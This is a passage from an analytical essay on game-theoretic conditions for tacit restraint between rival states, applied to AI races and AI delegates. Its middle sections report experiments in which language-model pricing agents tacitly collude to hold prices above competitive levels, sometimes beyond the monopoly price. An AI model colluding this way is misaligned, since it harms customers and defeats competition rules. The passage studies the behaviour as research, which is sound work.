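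In the first-strike example, fear lowers the limit on q considerably. Assume that a disarmed state gets nothing from then on, and that if both sides strike at once neither is disarmed and both get 1 per period. With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, peace is worth 30 and a first strike 27.5, so greed alone would not cause an attack. But a state that strikes at the same moment as its rival gets 10, while one that waits for the blow gets 4.5. The difference of 5.5 is larger than the 2.5 by which peace beats attacking, and peace fails. In general it survives only if

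q < (5 − 3/δ)/4.

At δ = 0.9 the limit is 0.42, compared with 0.59 for greed alone, and it cannot exceed 0.5 even with unlimited patience. If a disarmed victim lost 6 per period instead of receiving nothing, the limit would be 0.2. The fear of being exploited, which Jervis stressed, is therefore decisive once rivals have even slight doubts about each other.

Fearon takes fear much less seriously, and finds it far-fetched that two states in a stag hunt would fail to solve it by talking. Tacit restraint, however, has to work without talking. Rivals who can talk may be safer than Chassang and Padró i Miquel's condition implies, but that would be a reason for hotlines and treaties, not for relying on restraint that their delegates discover on their own.

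In the same model, if both sides know what peace is worth, more weapons on both sides always make peace more stable, because they make war worse for the attacker and so reduce F. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010) keep this result in the published version. If each side estimates the value of peace separately, more weapons help only when F and W together fall by more than S does. Semi-automatic rifles may fail this test, because they can hurt the victim of an ambush so much more than the attacker that fear grows by more than greed shrinks. Very large nuclear arsenals pass it, because they would leave both sides in ruins whoever fired first, so neither side would gain much by attacking or lose much by waiting.

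Chassang and Padró i Miquel offer this as a reason nuclear weapons seem to have kept the superpowers from fighting each other directly, while small arms feed civil wars in Africa. Their theory fits both observations, but they do not test whether it explains them. The theory also assumes that a large enough arsenal makes the order of attack unimportant, which is not true if one side can destroy the other's arsenal before it can be used.

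Unequal strength can also encourage restraint. A much stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a much weaker side gains little by launching one. The weaker side still needs enough weapons to make conquest unattractive.

*The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) gives a similar account of when fear takes hold. In its model, one side's aggression makes the other more aggressive if the losses from conflict are small and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it makes the other side more cautious.

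### When one side is growing stronger

The repeated game has the same payoffs in every period, but the balance of power between states can change. A state in decline may prefer to fight while it is still strong. Its rising rival could promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody could make it keep the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can cause war even between states that understand each other perfectly.

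Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes how it works. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in each period, and that war would destroy a fifth of its value and give the winner the rest for ever. The rising state would win with a probability of 0.3 now but 0.7 from the next period onwards. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 per period. If it waits, it can get at most the whole 1 in the present period. After that it must give its rival 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 in each period to avoid a war, which leaves 0.44 for itself. Its discounted average from waiting is

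(1 − δ) × 1 + δ × 0.44 = 1 − 0.56δ.

Fighting is better if 0.56 exceeds this, which happens when δ is above about 0.79. A patient state is readier to fight because it gives more weight to the long decline ahead, whereas patience has the opposite effect in tacit collusion. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the declining state attacks if the shift in power takes less than about five years and accepts the shift if it takes longer. How quickly either side's delegate can react makes no difference.

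Powell finds the same mechanism behind preemptive war. A state that negotiates instead of striking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which has the same effect as a sudden shift of power to the rival. In both cases, war follows when the shift is larger than what the two sides would save by staying at peace.

Fearon's historical example is Germany's fear of Russia in 1914. The Russian army was growing, and a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, with serious consequences for Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but the promise would have been worthless because Russia would have been tempted to use its advantage once it was stronger. In Fearon's view, this made Germany much more willing to risk a war, though it did not cause the war by itself. Fearon adds that a rising state may benefit from giving up some of its new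 strength to avoid an attack. In the classical balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that commitment problems create a significant risk that a state would attack before its rival got there. But such an attack may not be feasible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence on the other's progress would be too unreliable to show when to strike. If that is right, a state falling behind is less tempted to attack, but it also has no credible way to punish a rival for racing ahead.

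### Secure retaliation

Nuclear powers have responded to the danger of a first strike by making their forces hard to destroy. They put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, and they can keep bombers in the air. This lowers q and so makes retaliation possible again.

It matters more because nuclear retaliation is much worse than the mutual punishment in the example. Suppose a failed first strike brought the attacker −100 per period instead of 1. Even a state with unlimited patience would then hold back unless q was above 0.99. If the victim had 100 weapons and the attacker had to destroy each separately, a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all would require a 99.99 per cent success rate against each.

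The threat of retaliation must also be believable. A government that has already lost its cities gains little by destroying its enemy's, so the threat only weakly meets Ivaldi and colleagues' second condition, that the victim must find punishment worthwhile after the attack. But with so much at stake, even a small chance of retaliation can be enough to deter. If there were only one chance in ten that a surviving force would fire, and the attacker otherwise won, q would still have to be above about 0.9 for a perfectly patient attacker to find an attack worthwhile.

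Two states that can both retaliate after a nuclear attack still compete in other ways. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats building nuclear weapons as a prisoner's dilemma, but treats using them as a stag hunt when both sides have this ability. Such states may have little temptation to attack each other with nuclear weapons and still be tempted to build more. They can also compete over territory that neither would risk its cities for. The comparison with pricing is more useful in these lesser contests because both sides survive a breach and can respond to it.

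Hiding submarines protects them from attack but also makes them harder to monitor, because rivals cannot find them to count them. Better sensors might therefore make it easier both to detect cheating on a limit and to carry out a first strike.

### Whether AI could make a first strike reliable

Fearon returns to the question in an essay in the 2025 Perry World House collection, arguing that AI could undo nuclear deterrence only by providing a first strike that disarms a nuclear rival or an almost perfect defence against its weapons, and that neither is likely. To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same time. The plan would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, so even a very capable AI system could not reliably estimate its chance of success.

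The defender has many ways to respond, some of which need no advanced AI. It can add decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If missile defences improve, it can deliver weapons by other routes, such as underwater drones or smuggling. Fearon points to Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo, as a weapon that American missile defence seems to have encouraged.

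These arguments about what is hard in principle are more convincing on finding every weapon than on the problem of command. Fearon acknowledges that a cyberattack might disable a state's communications, but expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would also need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A few hours of paralysis might be enough for much of that. A single fault in shared software could also disable many weapons at once, whereas the 99.99 per cent figure was based on the assumption that the attacker had to defeat each one separately. Fearon recommends isolated networks and printed tables of random codes, which would reduce this risk if governments adopted them before a crisis.

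Leaders' beliefs about q may matter more than its true value. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought its rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear attack is unlikely even if first-strike prospects improve, and worries more about mutual fear during an intense crisis. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's condition describes this situation, in which neither side needs to want a war for one to start.

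Countermeasures against such an attack also have drawbacks. A state that fears for its deterrent may build more nuclear weapons, or hide some of them near or inside its rival's territory. Restraint in using nuclear weapons may therefore depend on states building more of them.

The objection still mostly holds where states have no secure means of retaliation. A state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally may lose a war in its first days. Even a nuclear power's conventional forces can be vulnerable. Fearon describes American forces in the western Pacific as already exposed to Chinese missiles, and AI could further improve the missiles' targeting. Dispersing and moving those forces would make them safer, as it does with nuclear weapons, but it takes time.

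The effect of cyber operations is less clear. AI that could find and disable an opponent's military networks while protecting those of its own side would greatly help an attacker. But if both sides had this ability, each would have reason to doubt that its own systems would work when needed, and Fearon suggests that this could make them slightly more cautious.

The defensive approach can extend beyond nuclear forces. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, instead of relying on winning or slowing the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. A state that could withstand its rival's lead would have less reason to attack before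 the rival gained one.

### Races for a breakthrough

A firm that loses a race for a new technology may also be unable to retaliate, because the winner has driven it out of the market. Ivaldi and colleagues add this possibility to their model of two sellers. In each period there is a probability ρ that one of them makes a discovery that ruins the other. Collusion on prices then requires

δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − ρ)).

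The patience threshold is 0.5 if ρ is zero and 0.67 if ρ is 0.25. If ρ is 0.5 or more, no amount of patience is enough. A seller has less to lose from a price war if it may soon be either ruined or alone in the market.

This resembles the result for a first strike, but the chance of a discovery in this model does not depend on whether anyone has cheated, so faster interaction does help. If that chance is 50 per cent a year and sellers change their prices monthly instead of annually, ρ falls to about 6 per cent and the threshold to 0.53.

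Restraint in the race itself is harder to sustain. Ivaldi and colleagues consider collusion on research and development very unlikely, because firms cannot easily observe each other's research and its results are uncertain and slow to arrive. Collusion on production capacity is also difficult, because once a firm has built a large factory, its rivals' best response may be to build less. Ivaldi and colleagues cite work by Kühn showing that firms cannot collude on capacity at all if demand is constant and factories never wear out. If demand grows or equipment wears out quickly, firms have to keep investing and can punish each other in later rounds. Computing for AI is closer to the second case, since demand has grown fast and chips soon become outdated. Rivals could therefore respond to each other's data centres more easily than to each other's discoveries.

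*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models a race between two countries. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, less than a half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger of misuse, accidents or war.

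When the countries choose only once, they are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(½ − x)(A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is the expected gain from accelerating alone. If c is larger, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the structure of a stag hunt.

In the repeated version, AGI fails to arrive in a given round with probability p, and its arrival ends the game. Until then, each round also brings ordinary returns from AI. Write m for each country's return if both keep to the baseline pace, r if both accelerate and t for a country that accelerates alone. If any acceleration leads both countries to accelerate permanently, restraint holds when

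c + [p/(1 − p)](m − r) > (1 − p)(½ − x)(A − B) + p(t − r).

Suppose A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 5, and the ordinary returns are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma (m = 3, r = 1 and t = 5). If the countries chose only once, they would face a prisoner's dilemma, since 0.2 × 80 = 16 is more than 5. If they choose repeatedly, they can sustain restraint when the chance of a breakthrough is below about 37 per cent per round. A country that accelerates for one round raises its chance of winning only in that round, and its rival can then accelerate too. A first strike, by contrast, gives the attacker its whole chance of victory at once.

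A race for a breakthrough falls between price competition and a first strike. Quick responses can deter racing, but only while the breakthrough is still far off and each side can see whether the other is accelerating. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification. They also assume that both countries weigh the benefits and dangers alike, and that the chance of a breakthrough stays constant. If that chance rises as research advances, restraint becomes harder to sustain as the race nears its end. The assumption that mutual restraint brings better ordinary returns than mutual acceleration (m > r) is also doubtful, because faster development might bring larger profits before the breakthrough.

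A newer RAND model gives less reason to expect repetition to produce restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single round between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The rivalry becomes less stable if the model adds decisive new weapons, repeated play or preemptive strikes. Repetition therefore does not guarantee restraint, and its effect depends on what a lead in one round allows a country to do in the next. Root finds that cooperation could become possible once the model includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse and the spread of the technology.

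Others disagree about how far shared danger changes the incentives. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is already a trust dilemma, in which each side does better to cooperate if it can rely on the other. They reason that if the technology would bring decisive military power, racing for it also raises the risks of war and of losing control of the AI. Tan's *The Suicide Region* starts from the observation that the United States and China are accelerating even though they acknowledge that the result could be a global catastrophe. Their acceleration does not show which game they are in, because countries in a trust dilemma also race if they distrust each other.

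Firms in such a race have some protection that states lack, because the law forbids them to sabotage each other's laboratories and a firm that comes second may be able to copy the winner or hire its staff. How much a state would lose by coming second depends partly on whether its weapons would still deter the winner. In the example above, restraint can last only if the chance of a breakthrough in each round is no higher than 37 per cent. Raising the gap between winning and losing from 80 to 400 would lower that limit to 16 per cent. A government that trusts its deterrent to survive a rival's breakthrough therefore has less reason to race for one.

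## How many rivals there are, how alike they are, and what they would limit

Most pricing experiments pair two sellers that run the same software, pursue the same goal and see the same information. There may be more than two rival states, and they differ in strength, patience and access to intelligence. Any AI delegates acting for them may well come from different developers. Several recent experiments with language model agents add sellers or make the sellers differ, and their results partly conflict.

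### From two sellers to five

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) used the market of Calvano and colleagues, with a mid-sized version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 running each seller. They instructed each agent to maximise its discounted profit, with a discount factor of 0.95. A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods at most. They ran each condition ten times.

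Keppo and colleagues compared prices in every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Measured this way, two agents settled on prices 22 per cent above the competitive level, three agents 36 per cent, four agents 11 per cent and five agents 3 per cent. Because the competitive price falls as sellers join the market, these figures understate how far prices were above the competitive level in the larger markets. The table uses the same demand function to calculate the correct benchmark for each market.

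| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Rise above it | Share of the way to the monopoly price | Periods to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 0.73 | 195 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 1.00 | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 0.42 | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 0.26 | Never |

On these figures, three sellers reached the full monopoly price, and even five charged noticeably more than the competitive price. The five never converged, so their price is the average of the lowest prices at the end of each run. Groups of more than three were still less able to keep prices high, and they took much longer to settle.

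In economic theory, extra sellers make cheating more tempting. With identical goods, the threshold for δ is 1 − 1/n for n sellers, because each seller gets a smaller share of the collusive profit, while a seller that undercuts the others still takes all of it for a round. The threshold rises from 0.5 with two sellers to 0.8 with five. In the market used here, a price cut attracts only some of the customers, so the threshold for the monopoly price is lower, about 0.40 with two sellers and 0.56 with four. Both are far below 0.95, so impatience does not explain why four agents did worse than two. The four seem to have had trouble finding a common price. Keppo and colleagues interpret the agents' notes the same way, because the notes became more defensive as sellers were added.

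States would have this trouble and others. A state that arms to punish one rival also alarms the rest, who may not know whom the weapons are meant for. Punishing a rival is a burden, and each state may wait for another to do it. Two powers that want mutual restraint may be unable to practice it because both need forces against a third. Five powers form ten pairs, and each pair may need its own understanding. These other problems don't arise among the sellers, who all compete in one market on the same terms. The experiments therefore probably understate how much harder restraint becomes with more than two states.

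### Sellers that differ

In other experiments, Keppo and colleagues kept to two sellers but made them differ. When one was set to count only current profit (δ = 0), the average price fell from 22 to 10 per cent above the competitive level. In theory it should have fallen to the competitive level, because restraint requires both sellers to be patient, and no threat can deter one that ignores the future. In the run they describe in detail, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted one about 1.60. The most profitable single-round reply to 1.65 is about 1.55, so the short-sighted seller undercut by less than would have maximised its profit in that round, and something other than the threat of punishment was keeping its price up.

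Unequal information had a slightly larger effect. One agent could see its rival's past prices and the other could not, and prices settled only 7 per cent above the competitive level. The model that Keppo and colleagues use to explain this assumes that a seller's rival detects a breach with probability ρ and never raises a false alarm. The seller then holds back if

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − P)).

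With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma (5, 3 and 1), the threshold is 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the probability that the rival detects a breach. It is 0.5 if the rival detects every breach and 0.8 if it detects one in four. A seller's restraint thus depends on what its rival can see, and the better-informed side has the opportunity to cheat, as in the run the paper describes. The agent that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60. The other tried 1.65, got no response, and ended up undercutting at 1.55.

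Pairing the model with a smaller version of itself made little difference to prices, which settled 21 per cent above the competitive level, though this took 458 periods. Pairing it with a Q-learning program kept prices from settling. They ended 2 per cent above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8 per cent above it if the program was still learning.

Keppo and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with a more capable model, GPT-5-mini, in five runs each. Two patient agents priced 57 per cent above the competitive level, compared with 36 per cent when one was short-sighted and 42 per cent when one had less information. The unlike pairs again charged less, but all three prices were above the monopoly price of 1.93, and the like pair's was the furthest above it. If both sellers charged the average price, the profit gain would be only about 0.14 for the like pair,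 against 0.96 and 0.83 for the unlike ones. The differences between the sellers therefore helped both their customers and the sellers themselves. The relevant measure for states is how much the rivals benefit from restraint, so these runs are poor evidence that differences between states would undermine restraint.

### Models from four developers

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) compared models from different developers. Four sellers used the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with the same instructions and information. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The GPT figure is negative mainly because prices in most of those markets drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped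 buying.

In the mixed markets, two sellers used one model and two used another, or each used a different one.

| Market | Profit gain | Average gain when the same models play only themselves | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
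| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

Pairs that included Gemini did better than their two models would suggest, and the other pairs did worse. Lee attributes this to the models' opening prices. Every Gemini agent started at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Both cut their prices for about 30 periods and then almost stopped reacting, so a market that started at a higher price tended to stop at a higher one. The GPT agents never stopped adjusting, and their partners kept responding to them. Only 11 of the 100 runs with a GPT seller settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without one.

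That last result is much better supported than the differences in profit. None of the seven mixing effects is statistically significant in Lee's main test after correction for the number of comparisons, although the effect for all four models is significant in a second test.

In the markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini kept prices high but DeepSeek profited more. The Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and had a profit gain of 0.59, while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and had a gain of 0.87. In every pairing, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Gemini's profits stayed below DeepSeek's because Gemini agents seldom responded to undercutting. After the first 30 periods, a Gemini agent that a rival had newly undercut lowered its own price in the next period only 22 per cent of the time. Deterrence therefore explains less of the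 high prices in these markets than the profit gains suggest.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found similar levels of collusion whether two simulated firms used the same model or different ones. The firms sold two products and chose how much of each to make, and they often split the market by each concentrating on one product. On a scale from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), pairs that used the same model scored between 2.80 and 3.20, and mixed pairs between 2.93 and 3.60. With 15 runs for each pairing, these differences are too small to support a firm conclusion.

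The experiments conflict partly because they varied different things. Two of the changes that Keppo and colleagues made, to an agent's goal and to its information, affect whether cheating is profitable. Lee and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept goals and information the same and changed only the software, as Keppo and colleagues did when they paired their model with a smaller one or with a Q-learning program. In those cases the outcome depends on how well the programs' pricing patterns fit together. The smaller model fitted well and prices hardly fell, whereas the Q-learning program that had stopped learning caused the largest drop of all, from 22 to 2 per cent. Like the GPT agents, that program kept changing its prices, so its partners had no steady price to match.

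Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also used a different measure. They scored how far the firms specialised, so their results could miss a change in prices. Their market may also have made agreement unusually easy. In the experiment they replicated, each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival, so there was an obvious way to divide the market whatever software the firms used. An instruction to avoid collusion drove GPT-5 Mini's prices almost down to cost in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, yet a written ban raised the score of paired GPT-5 Mini firms from 2.93 to 3.60 in the divided market. The difference in production costs might also explain this contradiction, because an agent that specialises in what it makes cheaply may not treat that as collusion.

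### Which differences would matter between states

The results on patience and information are the most likely to apply to states, because the reasoning behind them does not depend on prices. If two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, whether restraint lasts depends on the less patient one. That might be a government facing defeat at the next election, or a ruler who fears a coup. A delegate that faithfully serves such a government would share its impatience. But states are never as short-sighted as an agent with δ = 0, so the size of the effect in the experiment is little guide to its size between governments.

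Open and closed societies often have unequal information about each other. Suppose a closed state detects every breach by its open rival, but the open state detects only one in four of the closed state's breaches. The open state then needs a δ of at least 0.5 to hold back, and the closed state needs at least 0.8. Better satellites for the open state would help both states by making the closed state's restraint easier to believe.

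None of these experiments tested unequal power. A larger language model may reason better, but Keppo and colleagues gave it the same costs and customers as the smaller one, and it had no greater means of hurting its rival. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, offers a more useful comparison. In this model two states share a benefit from cooperation worth 1 a year. A state that cheats alone gets a per year until its rival notices, and when both cheat each loses c per year. A state with a share z of the benefit will keep to the deal if its rival notices cheating within

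(1/r) × ln[(a + c)/(a − z)] years,

where r is the yearly discount rate. The table shows the longest delay that still sustains restraint if a = 2 and r is 5 per cent.

| | The state gets half the benefit | The state gets a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivalry is costly for it (c = 1)** | 14 years | 9 years |
| **Rivalry is cheap for it (c = 0.2)** | 8 years | 3 years |

A state that can easily sustain a rivalry is strong in Fearon's sense, and it will keep to a poor deal only if monitoring is quick. A weaker state has more to lose from rivalry and will accept worse terms. Unequal power therefore narrows the range of limits that would last, though it does not rule out restraint, and the remaining limits tend to favour the stronger side.

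Differences between AI systems are the hardest finding to apply to rival states. Lee's ranking of models reflects the behavior of four cheap products in late 2026, and there is no reason to expect military delegates to behave the same way. But a participant that never settles could well be a problem between states too. If one state's delegate constantly makes small changes to patrols or alert levels, another state may treat each change as a signal and respond to it. Governments could reduce this risk by building delegates that ignore small changes, though a rival that knew this could advance in small steps.

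### What the rivals would settle on

Each seller in the pricing experiments chooses only a price, and because their costs and products are alike, the same price suits all of them. A state has to choose how much of each kind of weapon to hold. With five kinds of weapon and 15 possible levels of each, it would have 15⁵, or 759,375, possible forces to choose from. Its rival would have as many, perhaps made up of quite different weapons. These counts don't show how many submarines are equivalent to an armoured division, or how many data centres to a better algorithm.

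People can sometimes coordinate without talking if one solution stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such solutions focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Neither choice is especially good in itself, but each person could expect the other to think of it. Schelling thought limits in war work the same way. Enemies can arrive at a rule of "no gas" without talking, while "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom.

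Simple limits of this kind exist for weapons too, but each has a drawback. A complete ban is clear but hard to verify for anything that also has civilian uses. A freeze at present levels needs no calculation but favours whoever is ahead. Equal numbers look fair but may be worth more to a state with short borders than to one with long borders. The firms studied by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest that each state could instead leave its rival the field in which the rival is stronger, as a land power and a sea power might. But a firm that gives up a product loses only that product's profits, whereas a state that gives up its navy may be open to attack from the sea.

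Rival states may be unable to hold their arms at the lowest level. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They can cooperate by limiting their forces, but a "war constraint" restricts how low they can go. If both states held very few weapons, for instance, a small secret build-up might be enough for a successful attack. A limit that is easy to recognise may therefore be too low to be safe.

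A focal point can also keep rivals in a position that is bad for all of them. In four of Lee's 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, the price stayed at 3.00, where every agent had happened to start. Each seller earned less than half what it would have earned at the competitive price, yet the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Two states could similarly keep their arsenals at a familiar size long after both would have been better off with fewer weapons, because neither can tell how the other would interpret a reduction.

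### Why patience can delay a settlement

Under the textbook condition for restraint, patience always makes cooperation easier to sustain. Fearon (1998) argues that it also makes rivals bargain harder over the terms. States that want to cooperate usually have several possible deals and disagree about which is best. They must agree on one before they can enforce it. The longer they expect the deal to last, the more reason they have to hold out for better terms.

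Fearon models this stage as a war of attrition, in which both sides bear the cost of continued rivalry until one of them gives in. Only two deals are available. One state would get x of the yearly benefit under the deal it prefers and y under the other, and its rival would get the rest. Continued rivalry costs the two states c₁ and c₂ a year. If they do not settle at once, the average delay is

(x − y)/(r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]) years.

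If the whole benefit is at stake (x = 1 and y = 0) and rivalry costs each side 5 a year, the average delay is one year at a discount rate of 10 per cent, two years at 5 per cent and ten years at 1 per cent. A patient state gives more weight to the years in which it would enjoy the better deal and loses less by waiting for it. If rivalry cost each side only 1 a year, the average delay at 5 per cent would be ten years instead of two.

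These are averages for the slowest outcomes the model allows, and rivals may settle sooner if they can compromise. In standard bargaining models, two states settle at once if they know how much the rivalry harms each other and can make any offer they like. If each is unsure how much the rivalry harms the other, holding out can show that a state is able to withstand it, and the delay may return. Rivals who rely on tacit restraint cannot make offers. They can only hold their position or visibly back down, which is close to Fearon's war of attrition.

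Fearon finds this pattern in the early Cold War. In June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Dulles thought the arms race was costly but expected the Soviets to tire first. By the time of the SALT I talks, satellites had made monitoring possible, and the main disputes were over which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

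This does not show that patience caused the delay. Matthew Evangelista, who studied the same period, concluded that most American officials preferred the arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching. If so, there was nothing to bargain over. Fearon could not directly measure how much leaders valued the future, so he used the expected length of an agreement as a rough substitute. Long deadlocks over borders and in civil wars fit his prediction, as do the short-lived currency deals that governments often settle quickly. But borders and constitutions also matter more than a few weeks of exchange rates, and that alone could explain the difference.

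Coe and Vaynman, by contrast, blame the dangers of inspection for the rarity of arms control. Both explanations can be right, because states have little reason to bargain seriously over a deal they do not expect to be able to enforce. Someone who studied only serious negotiations would see mostly quarrels over terms, because cases where monitoring was hopeless would never have reached that stage.

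In Fearon's model, AI delegates could make deals easier to enforce without making them harder to reach. A delegate that detects cheating sooner allows more deals to last, and it does not lengthen the expected delay before a deal, which depends on the discount rate and not on the speed of detection. A delegate that valued the distant future more than its government does would keep a deal more reliably but take longer to agree to one.

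### When the rival gains more

Even a limit that would leave both states better off may fail if one of them would gain more. This relative-gains problem divided scholars of international politics in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Realists such as Joseph Grieco held that states often reject cooperation that would benefit them because they fear that others will gain more. If the realists are right, a state would refuse an outcome like that of the Gemini sellers in Lee's experiment, which did much better than under competition but not as well as the sellers that undercut them.

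Suppose a state values a deal at its own gain minus k times its rival's gain, so that k measures how much the rival's gain matters to it. At k = 0 it cares only about its own gain, and at k = 1 it cares only about the difference between the two gains. The Gemini sellers gained 0.59 while the DeepSeek sellers gained 0.87, so a state in the Gemini sellers' position would refuse the deal if k were above 0.59/0.87, or about 0.68. If k is 1 for both states, no deal can attract both, because one side's relative gain is the other's relative loss.

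Duncan Snidal argued that this result depends on there being only two states. If each of n states gives full weight to its relative position but compares itself equally with all the others, any one rival's gain counts for only 1/(n − 1) as much as the state's own. With three states, two can accept a deal as long as neither gains more than twice as much as the other, and with five the limit is four times. States that refuse such deals also fall behind those that make them. More rivals therefore weaken the relative-gains problem, although they make a common limit harder to find and enforce. Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

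Robert Powell took a different approach and asked why a state would care about its rival's gains in the first place. In Powell's model states care only about their own welfare, but a rival that gains more today may be able to use its advantage against them tomorrow. Whether this prevents cooperation depends largely on the cost of war. The reasoning can be put roughly as a condition. Suppose a limit would bring a state a gain of g now but would raise its rival's chance of winning a later war by Δp. Let V be what the state would lose by defeat, and s the chance that the rival would actually fight. The state should refuse the limit if

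g < δ × s × Δp × V.

If g = 2, δ = 0.9, Δp = 0.05 and V = 100, the right-hand side is 4.5 when war is certain, and the state refuses. If war would be so destructive that s is only 0.1, the right-hand side falls to 0.45 and the state accepts. Patience makes restraint less likely here, as it does for a declining state facing a rising rival.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of answering it. He thought Powell's model was more constructive, but argued that it left out other reasons for states to be sensitive to relative gains. Fearon's 1998 article criticizes Grieco's evidence, which came mainly from trade negotiations between the United States and the European Community. Both sides fought for better terms, but there was little sign that either feared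 the other would use its gains for military threats or economic extortion, and without such a fear this was ordinary hard bargaining.

Fearon also points out that a true relative-gains problem exists only if every way of dividing the benefits leaves at least one state fearing for its future. Suppose a limit on long-range missiles would favour a state with a large army. Its rival might accept the limit if it could keep some extra aircraft. The two would then only have to bargain over how many. The problem is more serious when nothing can make up for the advantage, or when the stronger side cannot credibly promise not to use it.

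Limits on AI could have lasting effects on the balance between two rival states. If the states froze their computing power at present levels, the leader would keep an advantage that might grow as its existing systems helped it design better ones. If they agreed on equal levels, the leader would give up a lead it might never recover. A state with a secure nuclear deterrent has less to fear from either arrangement, just as it has less to fear from a race for a breakthrough. A state without one may prefer an expensive race to a limit that would save both sides money.

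## Unspoken restraint between armed rivals in the past

Armed rivals have sometimes shown restraint without a treaty, and some cases are documented well enough to test the third premise, that rivalry between states has the features that sustain collusion among sellers. These cases differ greatly in pace. Soldiers in opposing trenches could return fire within minutes, while a government that cuts its plutonium production may wait years to learn whether its rival has done the same.

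### Truces between the trenches

On quiet stretches of the Western Front in the First World War, opposing soldiers often avoided killing each other for weeks at a time, although their commanders wanted them to fight. The sociologist Tony Ashworth reconstructed these truces from soldiers' diaries, letters and memoirs in *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980). The political scientist Robert Axelrod made them the main historical example in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), a study of how restraint can arise in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

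The men held their fire at mealtimes and did not shell the roads that brought up the enemy's rations, because the enemy could just as easily shell theirs. Each side could watch the other across no man's land, and units faced each other long enough to learn each other's habits. Troops leaving the line told their replacements about the local arrangements. Some gunners fired at the same spot at the same hour every day, which satisfied headquarters and gave the enemy time to take cover.

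If one side broke the truce, the other might fire two or three shots for every one it received. Snipers sometimes shot at a single point on a wall until they made a hole in it, to show what they could do if they chose.

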